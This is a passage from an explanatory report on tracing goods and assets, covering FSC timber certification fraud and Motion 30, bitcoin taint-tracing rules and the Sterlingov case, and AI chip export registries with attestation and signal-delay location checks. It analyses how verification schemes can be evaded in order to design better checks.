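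Earthsight's better argument is that the area of certified forest has fallen by 30% since Russia and Belarus left the system in 2022, while the number of firms licensed to handle FSC wood has risen by 37%. One would expect less certified wood to support fewer traders. FSC attributes the growth in licensed firms to market demand. It could be right, because each new firm may handle very little wood, and forest owners who used to sell certified wood without the label may now be using it. Someone would have to add up the volumes of wood to tell these explanations apart.

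Critics and FSC also disagree about who finds the false claims. Earthsight counted ten cases of fraud that FSC had confirmed on its website since 2017, and concluded that outsiders had apparently prompted all but one. FSC told Mongabay that its oversight was proactive, but gave no examples. The bamboo and birch investigations show that ASI can find hidden sales on its own once it has the data, but it often starts looking only after a journalist or campaigner pushes it to.

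### Motion 30

FSC developed an Online Claims Platform on which firms could match their transactions electronically, but dropped it after the firms objected over data privacy. FSC's *Motions Outcome* lists a proposal for system-wide volume tracking among the failed motions. FSC's members vote in three chambers, representing environmental, social and economic interests, and a motion needs a majority in each. The economic chamber, which includes the companies, had rejected similar measures before.

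In October 2025, the members passed Motion 30, which the British retailer Kingfisher had proposed and the conservation group WWF had seconded. In *FSC General Assembly 2025*, Dominic Robinson (2025), the head of a certification body that took part in the vote, explains that every trader would enter the volume and species of each certified sale into an online system, and the customer would confirm the sale in a "digital handshake".

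If Petek had entered its sales in the handshake system, the entries would have contradicted what it was telling its auditor. If it had not, its customers would have had no record of a certified purchase and could not have resold the plywood as certified. However, Robinson notes that the motion does not explicitly start the process with the forest managers, so a log trader might still be able to invent certified volume.

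Whether the motion obliges FSC to introduce the system is unclear from its public documents. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* gives the title as "A roadmap for a digital information and volume control system", and FSC shows the full text only to members. Published accounts of the contents disagree:

- Mongabay saw the latest version shortly before the vote. It provided for a study, followed by a vote in 2028 on whether to adopt the system.
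- Robinson, writing a month after the meeting, describes an assessment of costs, data security and effects on firms, and then a roadmap for introducing the system with a target date of 2030. He does not mention a second vote.
- Tree Frog Creative's *FSC Passed Motion to Control False Claims for FSC Products* (2025), a news digest, quotes a firm commitment to phase in a requirement for all certificate holders by 2030.

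The third account may quote an older draft, because Mongabay reports that earlier versions required adoption without another vote. The title and Robinson's account suggest that planning comes first and that the motion does not yet bind any trader. It is unclear whether the members must vote again in 2028.

FSC's actions since the vote also look more like preparation than enforcement. It has opened FSC Trace, its blockchain-based tracing platform, to all certificate holders and plans to keep developing it through 2026. FSC calls this an initial step towards "exploring practical approaches to volume tracking", so universal reporting is probably not yet settled. Before the vote, FSC had intended to make the platform mandatory only for supply chains it considered high-risk.

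A universal system takes time and money from every trader, including honest ones, which is the argument for going slowly. Jason Grant, who leads WWF's work on the motion, told Mongabay that moving too quickly could break the system. Earthsight wanted the system adopted without a second vote, because the companies that would have to report their volumes could use that vote to block it again.

FSC has found a cheaper way to use customers' knowledge. Since January 2026, its public database has named firms that told their auditors they had made no certified sales, so a customer who has bought certified wood from one of them can notice the contradiction. FSC and ASI also launched an investigation into Siberian larch in 2026, and FSC's *Joint consultation* (2026) announced a May public consultation on its chain-of-custody rules. On June 30, FSC (2026) said it had passed ASI a new report that raised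 concerns about firms' reporting and about how carefully certification bodies audit them.

### What laboratory tests add

Laboratory tests can sometimes expose a false claim even when all the records support it. Isotopes are atoms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. Their proportions in rain and soil vary by region, as do the amounts of trace elements such as strontium, and trees absorb both as they grow. A laboratory measures these traits in a piece of wood and compares them with samples from known places. This gives a probable origin, which is less certain where reference samples are few or where two regions have similar soil and climate.

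World Forest ID, a wood-testing organisation that Guillery co-founded and FSC helped to establish, published a study of certified birch in April 2025. Earthsight reports that 24 of the 52 certified samples tested (46%) did not come from where their sellers claimed. Some samples carried the label of PEFC, a rival scheme. Earthsight calculates that between 36% and 55% of the FSC samples had a false origin claim, assuming that 44 samples carried the FSC label. But the study put FSC's share of the samples at 88%, or 46 samples, which would narrow the range to 39–52%.

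A sample of 52 is small. Even if the researchers chose the pieces at random from the whole market, the true share of false origins could lie anywhere between about 33% and 60%. Laboratory errors matter less. Suppose that the test wrongly rejects 10% of correctly labelled wood and misses 10% of wrongly labelled wood. If 45% of the labels were wrong, the laboratory would report:

0.45 × 90% + 0.55 × 10% = 46%

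In the birch result, the errors almost cancel out. But if only 5% of labels in a trade were wrong, the same test would report 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 10% = 14%, nearly three times the true share. The result is therefore credible evidence of serious mislabelling in birch, which FSC itself regards as a risky product, but the 46% is not a valid estimate for paper or oak flooring.

The result is also hard to reconcile with FSC's failure to find any Russian purchases in firms' records. Experts cited by Mongabay think much of the wrongly labelled birch probably came from Russia or Belarus. Both findings can be true if dealers outside the FSC system changed the papers before a certificate holder bought the wood. Some of the birch may be old stock, because FSC does not object to Russian wood that firms bought before April 2022, but old stock should still be labelled with its true country of origin.

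Laboratory tests cannot detect a plywood maker who substitutes uncertified wood from the same area as the certified wood. FSC-certified plywood makers rely heavily on birch from Latvia and Estonia. If one Latvian forest is certified and its neighbour is not, but both have the same tree species, soil and rainfall, an isotope test will place wood from both in Latvia. A DNA test won't distinguish them either if the trees come from the same breeding population. The certificate records how the owner manages the forest, such as which trees are left standing, and this does not change the chemistry of the logs.

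The table shows what each method can detect when someone carries it out properly.

| False claim | Audit of the seller alone | Comparison with trading partners | Laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller hides certified sales from its auditor | Unlikely to detect it | Detects it if customers report their purchases | Detects it only if the wood has the wrong species or region |
| Russian birch arrives with consistent papers naming Latvia | Unlikely to detect it | Does not detect it | Likely to detect it |
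| A certified forest owner adds a neighbour's logs to his own and overstates his harvest | May detect it by inspecting the forest | Does not detect it | Does not detect it |

Tests are more conclusive when a supplier cheats by substituting a different species. In March 2024, the British consumer organisation Which? reported that some toilet paper sold as bamboo was made from wood. FSC announced an investigation in July and blocked a Chinese toilet paper company in October. A laboratory can settle such a case without checking invoices, because bamboo and wood have different fibres.

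A fish fillet without skin or head is hard to identify by eye, but a laboratory can identify the species by comparing a short stretch of its DNA with a reference library. DNA tests can therefore catch a supplier who sells a cheaper species as cod from a fishery certified by the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC). But they can't distinguish between the catches of a certified and an uncertified boat that fish the same stock of cod, because the fish have the same DNA.

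The rate of mislabelled species is therefore only a lower limit on the rate of false claims. Suppose inspectors test 1,000 fillets labelled as certified cod, of which 50 are another species and 100 are cod from uncertified boats. Even a perfect DNA test for species would find only the 50, or 5%, although 15% of the labels are false. To find the other 100, the inspectors would need landing records or the boats' positions at sea.

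### Used cooking oil

Biofuel makers turn used cooking oil into diesel. European Union rules favour fuel made from waste over fuel made from fresh vegetable oil, to reward recycling without encouraging farmers to clear forest for palm plantations. This can make used cooking oil worth more than fresh palm oil. Traders then have a reason to sell fresh palm oil as used, and European biofuel producers have long suspected that some imports are mislabelled in this way.

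Testing the oil is an unreliable way to tell whether it has been used. Frying leaves chemical traces, such as broken-down fats, but a trader can produce them by heating fresh oil, or mix in enough real waste to give a plausible reading. Many kitchens also fry in palm oil, so finding it in a tank doesn't prove that someone added fresh oil. Once a refinery has turned the mixture into diesel, the traces of frying are gone.

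Auditors therefore depend on records, which begin in thousands of restaurants, but they can at least check whether the reported amounts are plausible. If a collector reports 1,000 tonnes a year from 500 restaurants, the average is two tonnes each. If auditors visit a sample of kitchens and estimate an average of half a tonne each, the restaurants would account for only 250 tonnes, leaving 750 unexplained.

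EU law provides for a Union Database where firms are to record their renewable fuel transactions. If its records are complete, it can do for waste oil what Motion 30 is meant to do for wood. But someone still has to visit the restaurants to check the collectors' entries.

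## Tracing money and cryptocurrency after mixing

Bitcoin already has the kind of universal record that Motion 30 is meant to give the timber trade. Anyone can look up every transfer and its exact amount since the currency started in 2009. But if a thief combines stolen coins with honestly acquired ones and spends half of them, no one can tell from the record which half was stolen. English judges faced the same question about bank accounts two centuries ago, and programmers who trace bitcoins have borrowed one of their answers.

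### Who bears the loss when money is stolen

Someone who buys a stolen bicycle normally has to return it to its owner, even if he bought it in good faith. Money is an exception. A shopkeeper who accepts a stolen £10 note in good faith may keep it, and the victim has to pursue the thief.

Miller v Race (1758) settled in English law that someone who accepts a stolen banknote honestly and for value can keep it. A robber had taken a banknote from the mail, and an innkeeper named Miller later accepted it for its full value without knowing it was stolen. Race, a clerk at the Bank of England, recognised the note and refused to pay Miller or give it back. Lord Mansfield ruled for Miller. He rejected the common explanation that nobody can follow money because it carries no identifying mark, since Race had identified this note without difficulty. He reasoned instead that notes have to circulate, and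 that they could not if everyone who took one in payment had to investigate its past.

The exception covers only money, and *Bitcoin Redux* (Anderson, Shumailov and colleagues, 2018) found no country that treated bitcoin simply as money. A theft victim could therefore try to reclaim coins from an honest buyer. The Uniform Commercial Code has since moved towards Mansfield's position. Under 2022 amendments, which many American states have enacted, someone who buys a digital asset in good faith and without notice of another person's claim takes it free of that claim. But Cioffi, Levy and DeVito warn in *Keep your assets clean* (2025) that people who unwittingly hold coins connected to a crime may face legal consequences. Garrido's International Monetary Fund working paper, *Digital Tokens* (2023), lists good-faith acquisition among the questions that every country's law has to answer.

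Even when the law protects the people a thief pays, courts must still decide who owns the money left in his account. In Clayton's Case (1816), which arose from a bank failure, the court had to match withdrawals with deposits. The judge ruled that the first money paid in was the first to go out. Suppose a fraudster pays £60 of Anna's money into an empty account, then £40 of Ben's, and spends £50. Under first in, first out, he has spent £50 of Anna's money, so she recovers £10 and Ben recovers all £40. Under proportional sharing, each loses half, so Anna recovers £30 and Ben £20.

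In Barlow Clowes v Vaughan (1992), the English Court of Appeal preferred proportional sharing to first in, first out for the investors in a failed fund. MIT Technology Review's *We're getting closer to being able to track stolen bitcoins* (2019) therefore goes too far in describing first in, first out as the method that the law all over the world regards as fairest when a bank collapses. Anna and Ben are equally innocent, and it is hard to see why Anna should lose £50 because her money arrived first.

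### How Bitcoin coins lose their separate histories

A bitcoin has no serial number. Each transaction lists inputs and outputs, and an output is an amount assigned to an address, which works like an account number. To spend an output, its owner signs a new transaction that uses all of it as an input. If the output is larger than the payment, the rest returns to the owner as a new output, called change. Anyone can trace the inputs back through earlier transactions to the coins' creation.

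Suppose a wallet, the software that holds a user's secret keys, receives 3 stolen coins and then 7 clean ones. If the owner spends the two amounts in separate transactions, the stolen coins remain as recognisable as Miller's banknote. But if he combines both amounts in a single transaction to pay a shopkeeper 5 coins, the ledger shows inputs of 3 and 7 and outputs of 5 (the payment) and 5 (the change). The ledger doesn't link particular inputs to particular outputs, so searching it further can't separate the stolen coins from the clean ones. The payment and the change share the same history, which is 30% stolen.

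Möser, Böhme and Breuker (2014), in *Towards Risk Scoring of Bitcoin Transactions*, defined two rules for such cases. Under "poison", any contact with stolen coins taints the whole transaction. Under "haircut", every output carries the same share of taint as the combined inputs. The rolling-average form of mass balance treats a sawmill's boards in much the same way. Anderson, Shumailov and Ahmed, in *Making Bitcoin Legal* (2018), proposed applying the first-in, first-out rule of Clayton's Case instead.

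| Rule | Tainted coins in the payment of 5 | Tainted coins in the change of 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Haircut | 5 × 3/10 = 1.5 | 5 × 3/10 = 1.5 | 3 |
| First in, first out | 3 | 0 | 3 |

### What each rule does to innocent holders

If the authorities confiscate tainted coins, the shopkeeper loses all 5 under poison, 3 under first-in-first-out, and 1.5 under haircut. He could hardly have avoided this if he accepted the payment before the victim reported the theft. Blacklisting only the thief's address would spare the shopkeeper but would be useless, because anyone can create new addresses at no cost and move the coins there. Möser and colleagues therefore argue that a blacklist has to follow the coins from holder to holder.

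Under poison, losses grow as the stolen coins circulate. In an example by Möser and colleagues, a thief steals 7 coins, and later holders combine them with clean ones. By the time the blacklist takes effect, two outputs worth 19 coins and 1 coin contain stolen funds, and their holders lose all 20 coins. Under haircut, they lose 6.3 and 0.7 coins, a total equal to the 7 stolen.

Poison also makes people afraid to combine their coins, since a single theft discovered later could void every coin in the transaction. A crime discovered years later could void a large part of the currency, so Möser and colleagues suggest a time limit on blacklisting. However, a saboteur who sends stolen coins to a stranger's address cannot ruin the stranger's other coins unless the stranger spends them together with the stolen ones.

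Even a small risk of blacklisting makes coins less interchangeable. A newly created coin has no past owners who could have stolen it, so a careful buyer should pay slightly more for it than for one that has changed hands a hundred times. Anderson and colleagues compare traceable coins to tagged sheep. If a farmer's ten sheep wandered into his neighbour's flock, a Roman court would have let him take back any ten. Sheep now carry electronic tags, so he can recover his own.

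Haircut keeps the total amount of taint correct but spreads it very thinly across addresses. Anderson and colleagues traced coins from 132 well-known crimes up to 2016. The 2012 theft of 46,653 bitcoins from Linode, a web-hosting company, had tainted 2,694,051 addresses (almost 5% of all addresses) under haircut, but only 371,544 (about 0.67%) under first in, first out. In the sequel, they started a new run from 56 crimes and reported 16,855,619 tainted addresses (93%) under haircut and 245,120 (1.35%) under first in, first out.

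The jump from 5% to 93% for the same theft is hard to explain, and the percentages imply that one run counted about 55 million addresses and the other about 18 million. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight. But haircut probably does taint more addresses than first in, first out, since it tainted about 7 times as many in one run and about 69 times as many in the other.

Anderson and colleagues call first in, first out more precise, which is true only in the sense that it points to fewer people. No fact determines which of the mixed coins the thief spent, so no rule can find the right ones more often than another. Under haircut, an address that holds a millionth of a stolen coin counts as tainted, although its owner would barely notice losing that fraction. *Bitcoin Redux* likens confiscation under haircut to a tax on all users. Under first in, first out, most users lose nothing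 and an unlucky few lose a great deal.

The thief may also influence who receives the stolen coins. In the example he keeps 5 clean coins, and the shopkeeper receives all 3 stolen ones. If the transaction had listed the 7 clean coins first, the shopkeeper's payment would have been entirely clean. The sender's software decides this order, whereas the depositors in Clayton's Case could not change the dates of their deposits.

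First-in, first-out tracing gives every fraction of a coin a single history, so a buyer can trace a coin back before accepting it and get a definite answer. Investigators still face a mass of data. In *Tendrils of Crime*, Ahmed-Rengers, Shumailov and Anderson (2019) found that even the improved tracing methods produce very few data points that matter to an investigation.

Mixing services pool coins from many customers and pay them out again to obscure where they came from. Anderson and colleagues would make an exception for these services and apply poison to everything that comes out, because later owners can see in the ledger that the coins were mixed and can hardly claim good faith. This is harsh on customers who only wanted privacy. According to US government figures reported by The Rage, a news site on financial privacy, the mixing service Bitcoin Fog processed about $336 million in bitcoin,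 of which $78 million, or 23%, was related to illegal online markets. Some of the rest may also have been criminal, but applying poison would taint all of it without proof that it was.

### How accurate is commercial tracing?

A taint rule marks coins, but to catch a thief the police also need to know who controls an address. Banks know their customers' names but see only their own part of the payment system. Möser and colleagues point out that with Bitcoin, investigators see every transaction but don't know the names. Companies such as Chainalysis sell software to group addresses that probably belong to the same person or business.

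Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) describes three methods that Chainalysis uses in its program, Reactor:

- Reactor assumes that all the inputs of a transaction belong to one owner, since people rarely share their secret keys.
- It looks for habits in how a particular service builds its transactions.
- It adds information from outside the ledger, such as court documents, leaked data and exchanges' records.

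The assumption that all inputs to a transaction belong to the same owner fails when several people build a transaction together. *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* (2023) removed such transactions before applying the assumption. It avoided other ways of clustering addresses because they tended to link people with no connection to each other.

The accuracy of Reactor became a central dispute in United States v. Sterlingov. Prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog, and their experts used Reactor to attribute over 900,000 addresses to the service. Earlier courts had mostly considered such analysis in applications for search warrants. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test* explains that the police need only show probable cause to get a warrant. But at a trial, the judge must decide whether an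 expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear.

Sterlingov's lawyers objected that nobody had peer-reviewed Reactor and that it had no known error rate, and they fought over access to its methods. According to a court opinion excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, Chainalysis produced a more detailed account of how Reactor recognises habits only after the government's experts had written their reports, and the defence received it at the court's urging.

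In February 2024, the judge admitted the evidence. According to Money Laundering Watch, he accepted that Chainalysis had compiled no error rate, but he relied on other support. This included a review by a cooperating defendant in another matter, who checked a set of clustered addresses and found 99.9146% of them correct. If the same rate applied to Bitcoin Fog, about 770 of the 900,000 addresses would be wrong.

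But we cannot assume that it does. One person's addresses may be much easier to cluster than those of a service designed to confuse investigators. Errors also tend to come in groups, because one false link between two clusters assigns every address in one of them to the wrong owner. The figure also doesn't account for addresses that Reactor failed to include. A Chainalysis witness testified that the program is more likely to leave addresses out than to add wrong ones.

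The undercover payments that government agents made through Bitcoin Fog are more relevant, since they tested Reactor on the service in dispute. Reactor attributed the addresses correctly, and an FBI analyst confirmed the result by tracing the payments by hand. The judge also noted that competing software had given similar, though not identical, results. This similarity is weaker support, because two programs that make the same assumption about shared inputs will make the same mistakes.

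A jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024. *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* (Keely, 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction on September 25, 2026, and found the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable. The rulings do not establish how often Reactor is wrong. Prosecutors also had internet records, forum posts and material found in Sterlingov's possession, so the case did not depend on the software alone.

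Academics have struggled to measure the error rate because they rarely know who owned an address. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) describes a lack of verified data on which outputs are change. Researchers need this data to check a program's guesses. According to *Exploring Unconfirmed Transactions for Effective Bitcoin Address Clustering* (2023), tracing companies may have suitable data but do not publish it, and the public labels that many studies use instead may contain errors.

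Exchanges buy a different product, a risk report on particular coins, and the evidence for its reliability is worse. Anderson and colleagues bought several reports on coins they already knew were suspect. One company rated a coin "medium risk" although a significant part of it had been publicly reported stolen. Another gave no scam alert for a main address of Cryptolocker, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. These were a few hand-picked cases from 2018, so a failure rate can't be calculated from them. Still, the incentives are poor, since an exchange that wants to show it checked may be happy with a report that finds nothing.

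### Exchanges and issuers as points of control

Nobody can reverse a Bitcoin transfer, so even a perfect trace does not return a stolen coin. Someone must also be able to seize the coin or refuse to accept it. Regulators mostly rely on exchanges, where people trade bitcoin for ordinary money. *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* places the final step of laundering at these exchanges. Möser and Narayanan note in *Effective Cryptocurrency Regulation Through Blacklisting* that activity entirely within a cryptocurrency has remained largely out of regulators' reach.

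In 2013 the US Treasury told cryptocurrency exchanges to register and verify their customers' identities. Banks already do this, and some governments have proposed similar checks for cloud-computing customers. If the shopkeeper brings his 5 coins to a registered exchange, the exchange can link them to his identity, but it cannot tell from the ledger whether to seize 5 coins, 3 or 1.5, because that depends on which rule the law adopts. Anderson and colleagues propose that exchanges seize only the stolen part and return it to the victim, while people who buy from a regulated exchange in good faith become the lawful owners. Under this proposal, a customer may still check a coin, find it clean and send it to the exchange just before a victim reports it stolen.

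Exchanges also interrupt the trail. Anderson and colleagues found that many no longer kept each customer's coins apart but owed customers an amount from a common pool, as a bank does. If Alice pays Bob and both use the same exchange, the exchange changes two balances in its own books, and nothing appears on the public ledger. A stolen coin that Alice deposited may later go to a customer who has never dealt with her. One victim of a theft from the exchange Mt. Gox saw his balance drop to zero. Anderson and colleagues found four equal outgoing transactions that day that added up to the missing amount, but they could not trace the money further.

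Stablecoins are tokens that their issuers promise to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money. The companies that issue USDT and USDC, two of the largest stablecoins, can block an address so that its owner can no longer move the tokens held there. The GENIUS Act, which the US Congress passed in 2025, requires licensed issuers to be technically able to carry out lawful freezing orders. An issuer can therefore stop a thief who never uses an exchange, provided it blocks his address before he transfers the tokens.

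Mixtures are still a problem when an issuer can freeze tokens. USDT and USDC record a balance for each address rather than separate coins, so an address that receives 3 stolen tokens and 7 clean ones holds 10. Blocking the address freezes all 10, as under poison. If the thief has already exchanged the tokens for bitcoin, the issuer has to decide whether to block the seller, who may have accepted the tokens as honestly as Miller accepted his banknote.

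## Tracking AI chips by serial number and location

Buyers will accept any AI chip of the same model, but each chip remains a separate object that can be identified by its serial number. A stolen stablecoin, by contrast, becomes indistinguishable from the rest of the balance it joins.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give further reasons to regulate AI through its hardware. Large AI projects are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Sellers can withhold chips, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share. Only a few companies can design and manufacture advanced chips, so a regulator could record nearly all of these chips at the source.

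The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Smugglers have since moved large numbers of chips through other countries, which provides some evidence of how well chips can be traced in practice.

### A chip registry step by step

Sastry and colleagues include an international registry of AI chips in their list of possible policies. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the general approach, which is to locate chips at one point in time and then keep them under watch. A registry built along these lines would work in four steps:

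1. The factory gives each chip a unique identifier and enters it in the registry. When a server maker installs the chip, it records which server the chip went into.
2. At every sale, the seller enters the buyer's name and the buyer confirms receipt, much like the digital handshake that Motion 30 proposes for timber. Until the buyer confirms, the seller remains responsible for the chip.
3. Inspectors visit data centres and compare the chips they find with the registry. Between visits, cameras or signals from the chips themselves can show that nothing has left.
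4. When a chip breaks or becomes obsolete, the owner hands it in or destroys it in front of a witness. Otherwise a smuggler could report working chips as scrap.

Owners of chips already in use would have to declare them, and inspectors would have to check the declarations. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread a single training run over many sites.

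Inspectors can check for missing chips without looking at every one, by drawing serial numbers at random from the registry and locating the matching chips. If 5% of the chips registered at a site are missing, each number drawn has a 95% chance of belonging to a chip that is there. The chance that 60 draws turn up no missing chip is therefore 0.95^60, or about 5%. If only 0.5% of the chips are missing, inspectors need about 600 draws to be equally confident. They must draw from the registry because a sample taken from the racks can include only chips that are present.

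A large gap is much easier to find. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The difference of about 50,000 is 37% of the imports. If those chips were missing, ten serial numbers picked at random from the imports would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

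But the missing chips could also be in a warehouse or at a site that Nvidia did not catalogue. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its processors. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026. The dispute would be easier to settle if each side had to list serial numbers and locations instead of giving a total.

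Serial numbers can also help trace chips after they have been diverted. On November 27, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a system with 72 banned Nvidia chips had been installed at a data centre in Shanghai. It identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later, Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the system, said it had matched the numbers to shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, Gigabyte did not know how the system had reached Shanghai, and believed it had since sold the same customer more equipment.

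Gigabyte could identify the last known buyer from its records within days, but nobody had checked them for about a year. With a registry and regular inspections, the customer would have had to show inspectors the system or say who had bought it. The record would still have ended once the system entered China, because a Chinese reseller would have no reason to report a sale to an American registry. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips inside China does not break Chinese law.

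### How many chips have reached China

The research institute Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with 90% confidence that the total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a B200, which is newer and faster, counts as about two and a half. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity. These figures exclude chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent over the internet.

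Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains. Indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025 describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI reduces the total, then scales the result up to account for undiscovered smuggling.

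The estimate depends most on the assumed detection rate. If half of the alleged 300,000 reached China, and investigators discover a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000. At a 10% detection rate the total is 1.5 million, and at 80% it is about 190,000. Epoch AI uses a median rate of about 25%, influenced by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, though nobody knows whether chip smugglers are as good at hiding as tax evaders. Its main text gives the range as 10–80%, but a footnote gives 10–60%.

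The second method starts with the number of distributors selling banned chips in China, which reporters in 2024 put between 70 and 100. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, which it estimates at between 204 and 12,000. It allows for some sellers having handled more between April and July 2025, when there was a ban on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules. It also adds chips that users import without a seller, which it estimates are about 18% of the total.

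The diversion route gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, and the resale route gives 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines them by repeatedly drawing a value from each and taking a weighted average. Two low draws rarely coincide, so the combined range starts at 290,000, which is higher than the lower end of either route. But the two routes' errors are probably related, because both routes rely heavily on the same kind of press report and a few cases appear in both. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published range, and a total of 200,000 is more likely than that range implies.

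The main earlier estimate came from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025). They searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Where sellers stated their stock, listings for servers offered about 1,200 processors each and listings for separate cards about 400. This implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. The researchers called these data patchy and likely unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and several may be offering the same stock, but the search will also have missed some sellers.

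The CNAS estimate covers only 2024, so it should not be compared with Epoch AI's 660,000. Epoch AI published figures that allow a fairer comparison, including a later estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

| Estimate | Period | Median number of chips | 90% range | Median in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 | 159,000 |
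| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000–1,012,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000–1,086,000 | 663,000 |

For 2024, the two estimates differ more in computing capacity than in the number of chips, because Epoch AI assumes that a larger share of the smuggled chips were H100s or the similar H200s rather than older A100s. Their agreement on the number of chips is weak support for either estimate, because Epoch AI took its number of sellers for 2024 and most of its sales volumes from CNAS. ChinaTalk also built on the CNAS figure.

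Trade statistics provide a more independent check, similar to the shipper-receiver comparisons in nuclear accounting. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. According to an analysis from September 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, this gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs records can also differ for innocent reasons. For example, when goods travel through a third country, one office may record where they were made while the other records where they went next. But it would take many such cases to explain a sixfold difference.

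### Binding an identity to the chip

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The case is the largest in Epoch AI's database. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), prosecutors say that an intermediary company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. About $510 million of them were allegedly sent to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. The prosecutors also allege that replica servers were used to deceive inspectors. No court has yet tested these allegations.

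If the allegation about replicas is true, it exposes a weakness in any audit of labels. An inspector who counts cases and reads their numbers can confirm that cases with those numbers are in the room, but has to assume that the chips matching those numbers are inside. If replicas pass the inspection as often as real servers do, the inspection provides no evidence of whether the servers are real.

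Engineers can put a chip's identity inside the chip itself, so that inspectors don't have to rely on its label. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip's circuits and keeps a record of the matching public key. To check the chip, an inspector's computer sends it a random number, and the chip returns the number signed with its secret key. The number is different each time, so a recording of an earlier answer is useless. A replica without the key cannot produce a valid signature, even if its label is a perfect copy.

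Nvidia uses this technique, called attestation, in its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia, a customer installs a small program on its servers that collects measurements of each processor's built-in software and settings. The processor signs these using certificates that lead back to Nvidia. An Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and reports a pass or a fail, daily or whenever the customer asks.

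Attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200 belong to the older Hopper generation, which Fleet Intelligence can monitor but not attest. Epoch AI estimates that Hopper chips made up about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024. An inspector still has to examine Hopper hardware, although Scher and Thiergart mention that a second, secure processor could be added alongside an existing chip to report on it.

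If someone extracts a chip's secret key, any computer can imitate the chip and produce valid signatures. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem and doubt that current chips could withstand a determined government. One remedy under study is an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering.

### Checking location by signal delay

A valid signature shows which chip answered but not where it was. An operator in Malaysia could pass the inspector's question on to a chip in China and send back the reply. The detour takes time, however, and no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second. A server at a known place can therefore measure how long the chip takes to answer and calculate the greatest distance it could be from the server:

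greatest distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. The distance is halved because the signal has to travel there and back.

A 1,500 km limit is precise enough in some places but not in others. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. A chip in Hanoi would have to answer a nearby server in less than a millisecond to show that it is not in China, because the border is about 140 km away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

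The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre than in empty space, so over fibre alone the chip in the example would be at most 1,000 km away. But an inspector who wants a guarantee has to use the speed in empty space, since part of the route might be a radio link. The chip also needs time to produce its signature. If this takes 5 milliseconds, the test cannot show that the chip is closer than 750 km, even if it is in the next room.

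A fast answer is strong evidence that the chip is near the server, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow answer is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because network traffic or a deliberate delay could also explain it. A smuggler who has extracted the chip's key can fake a fast answer by putting a copy of the key in a computer close to the server and leaving the chip in China.

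A chip that doesn't respond to a location check may have been smuggled or may just be switched off. If 2% of a fleet of 10,000 chips are off for repairs on a given day, 200 won't respond, and a smuggler who has removed 100 chips could report them as part of that group. Location checks still help, because inspectors can concentrate on the 200 chips that didn't respond and skip the other 9,800, much as nuclear inspectors skip containers with intact seals.

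### Costs and industry objections

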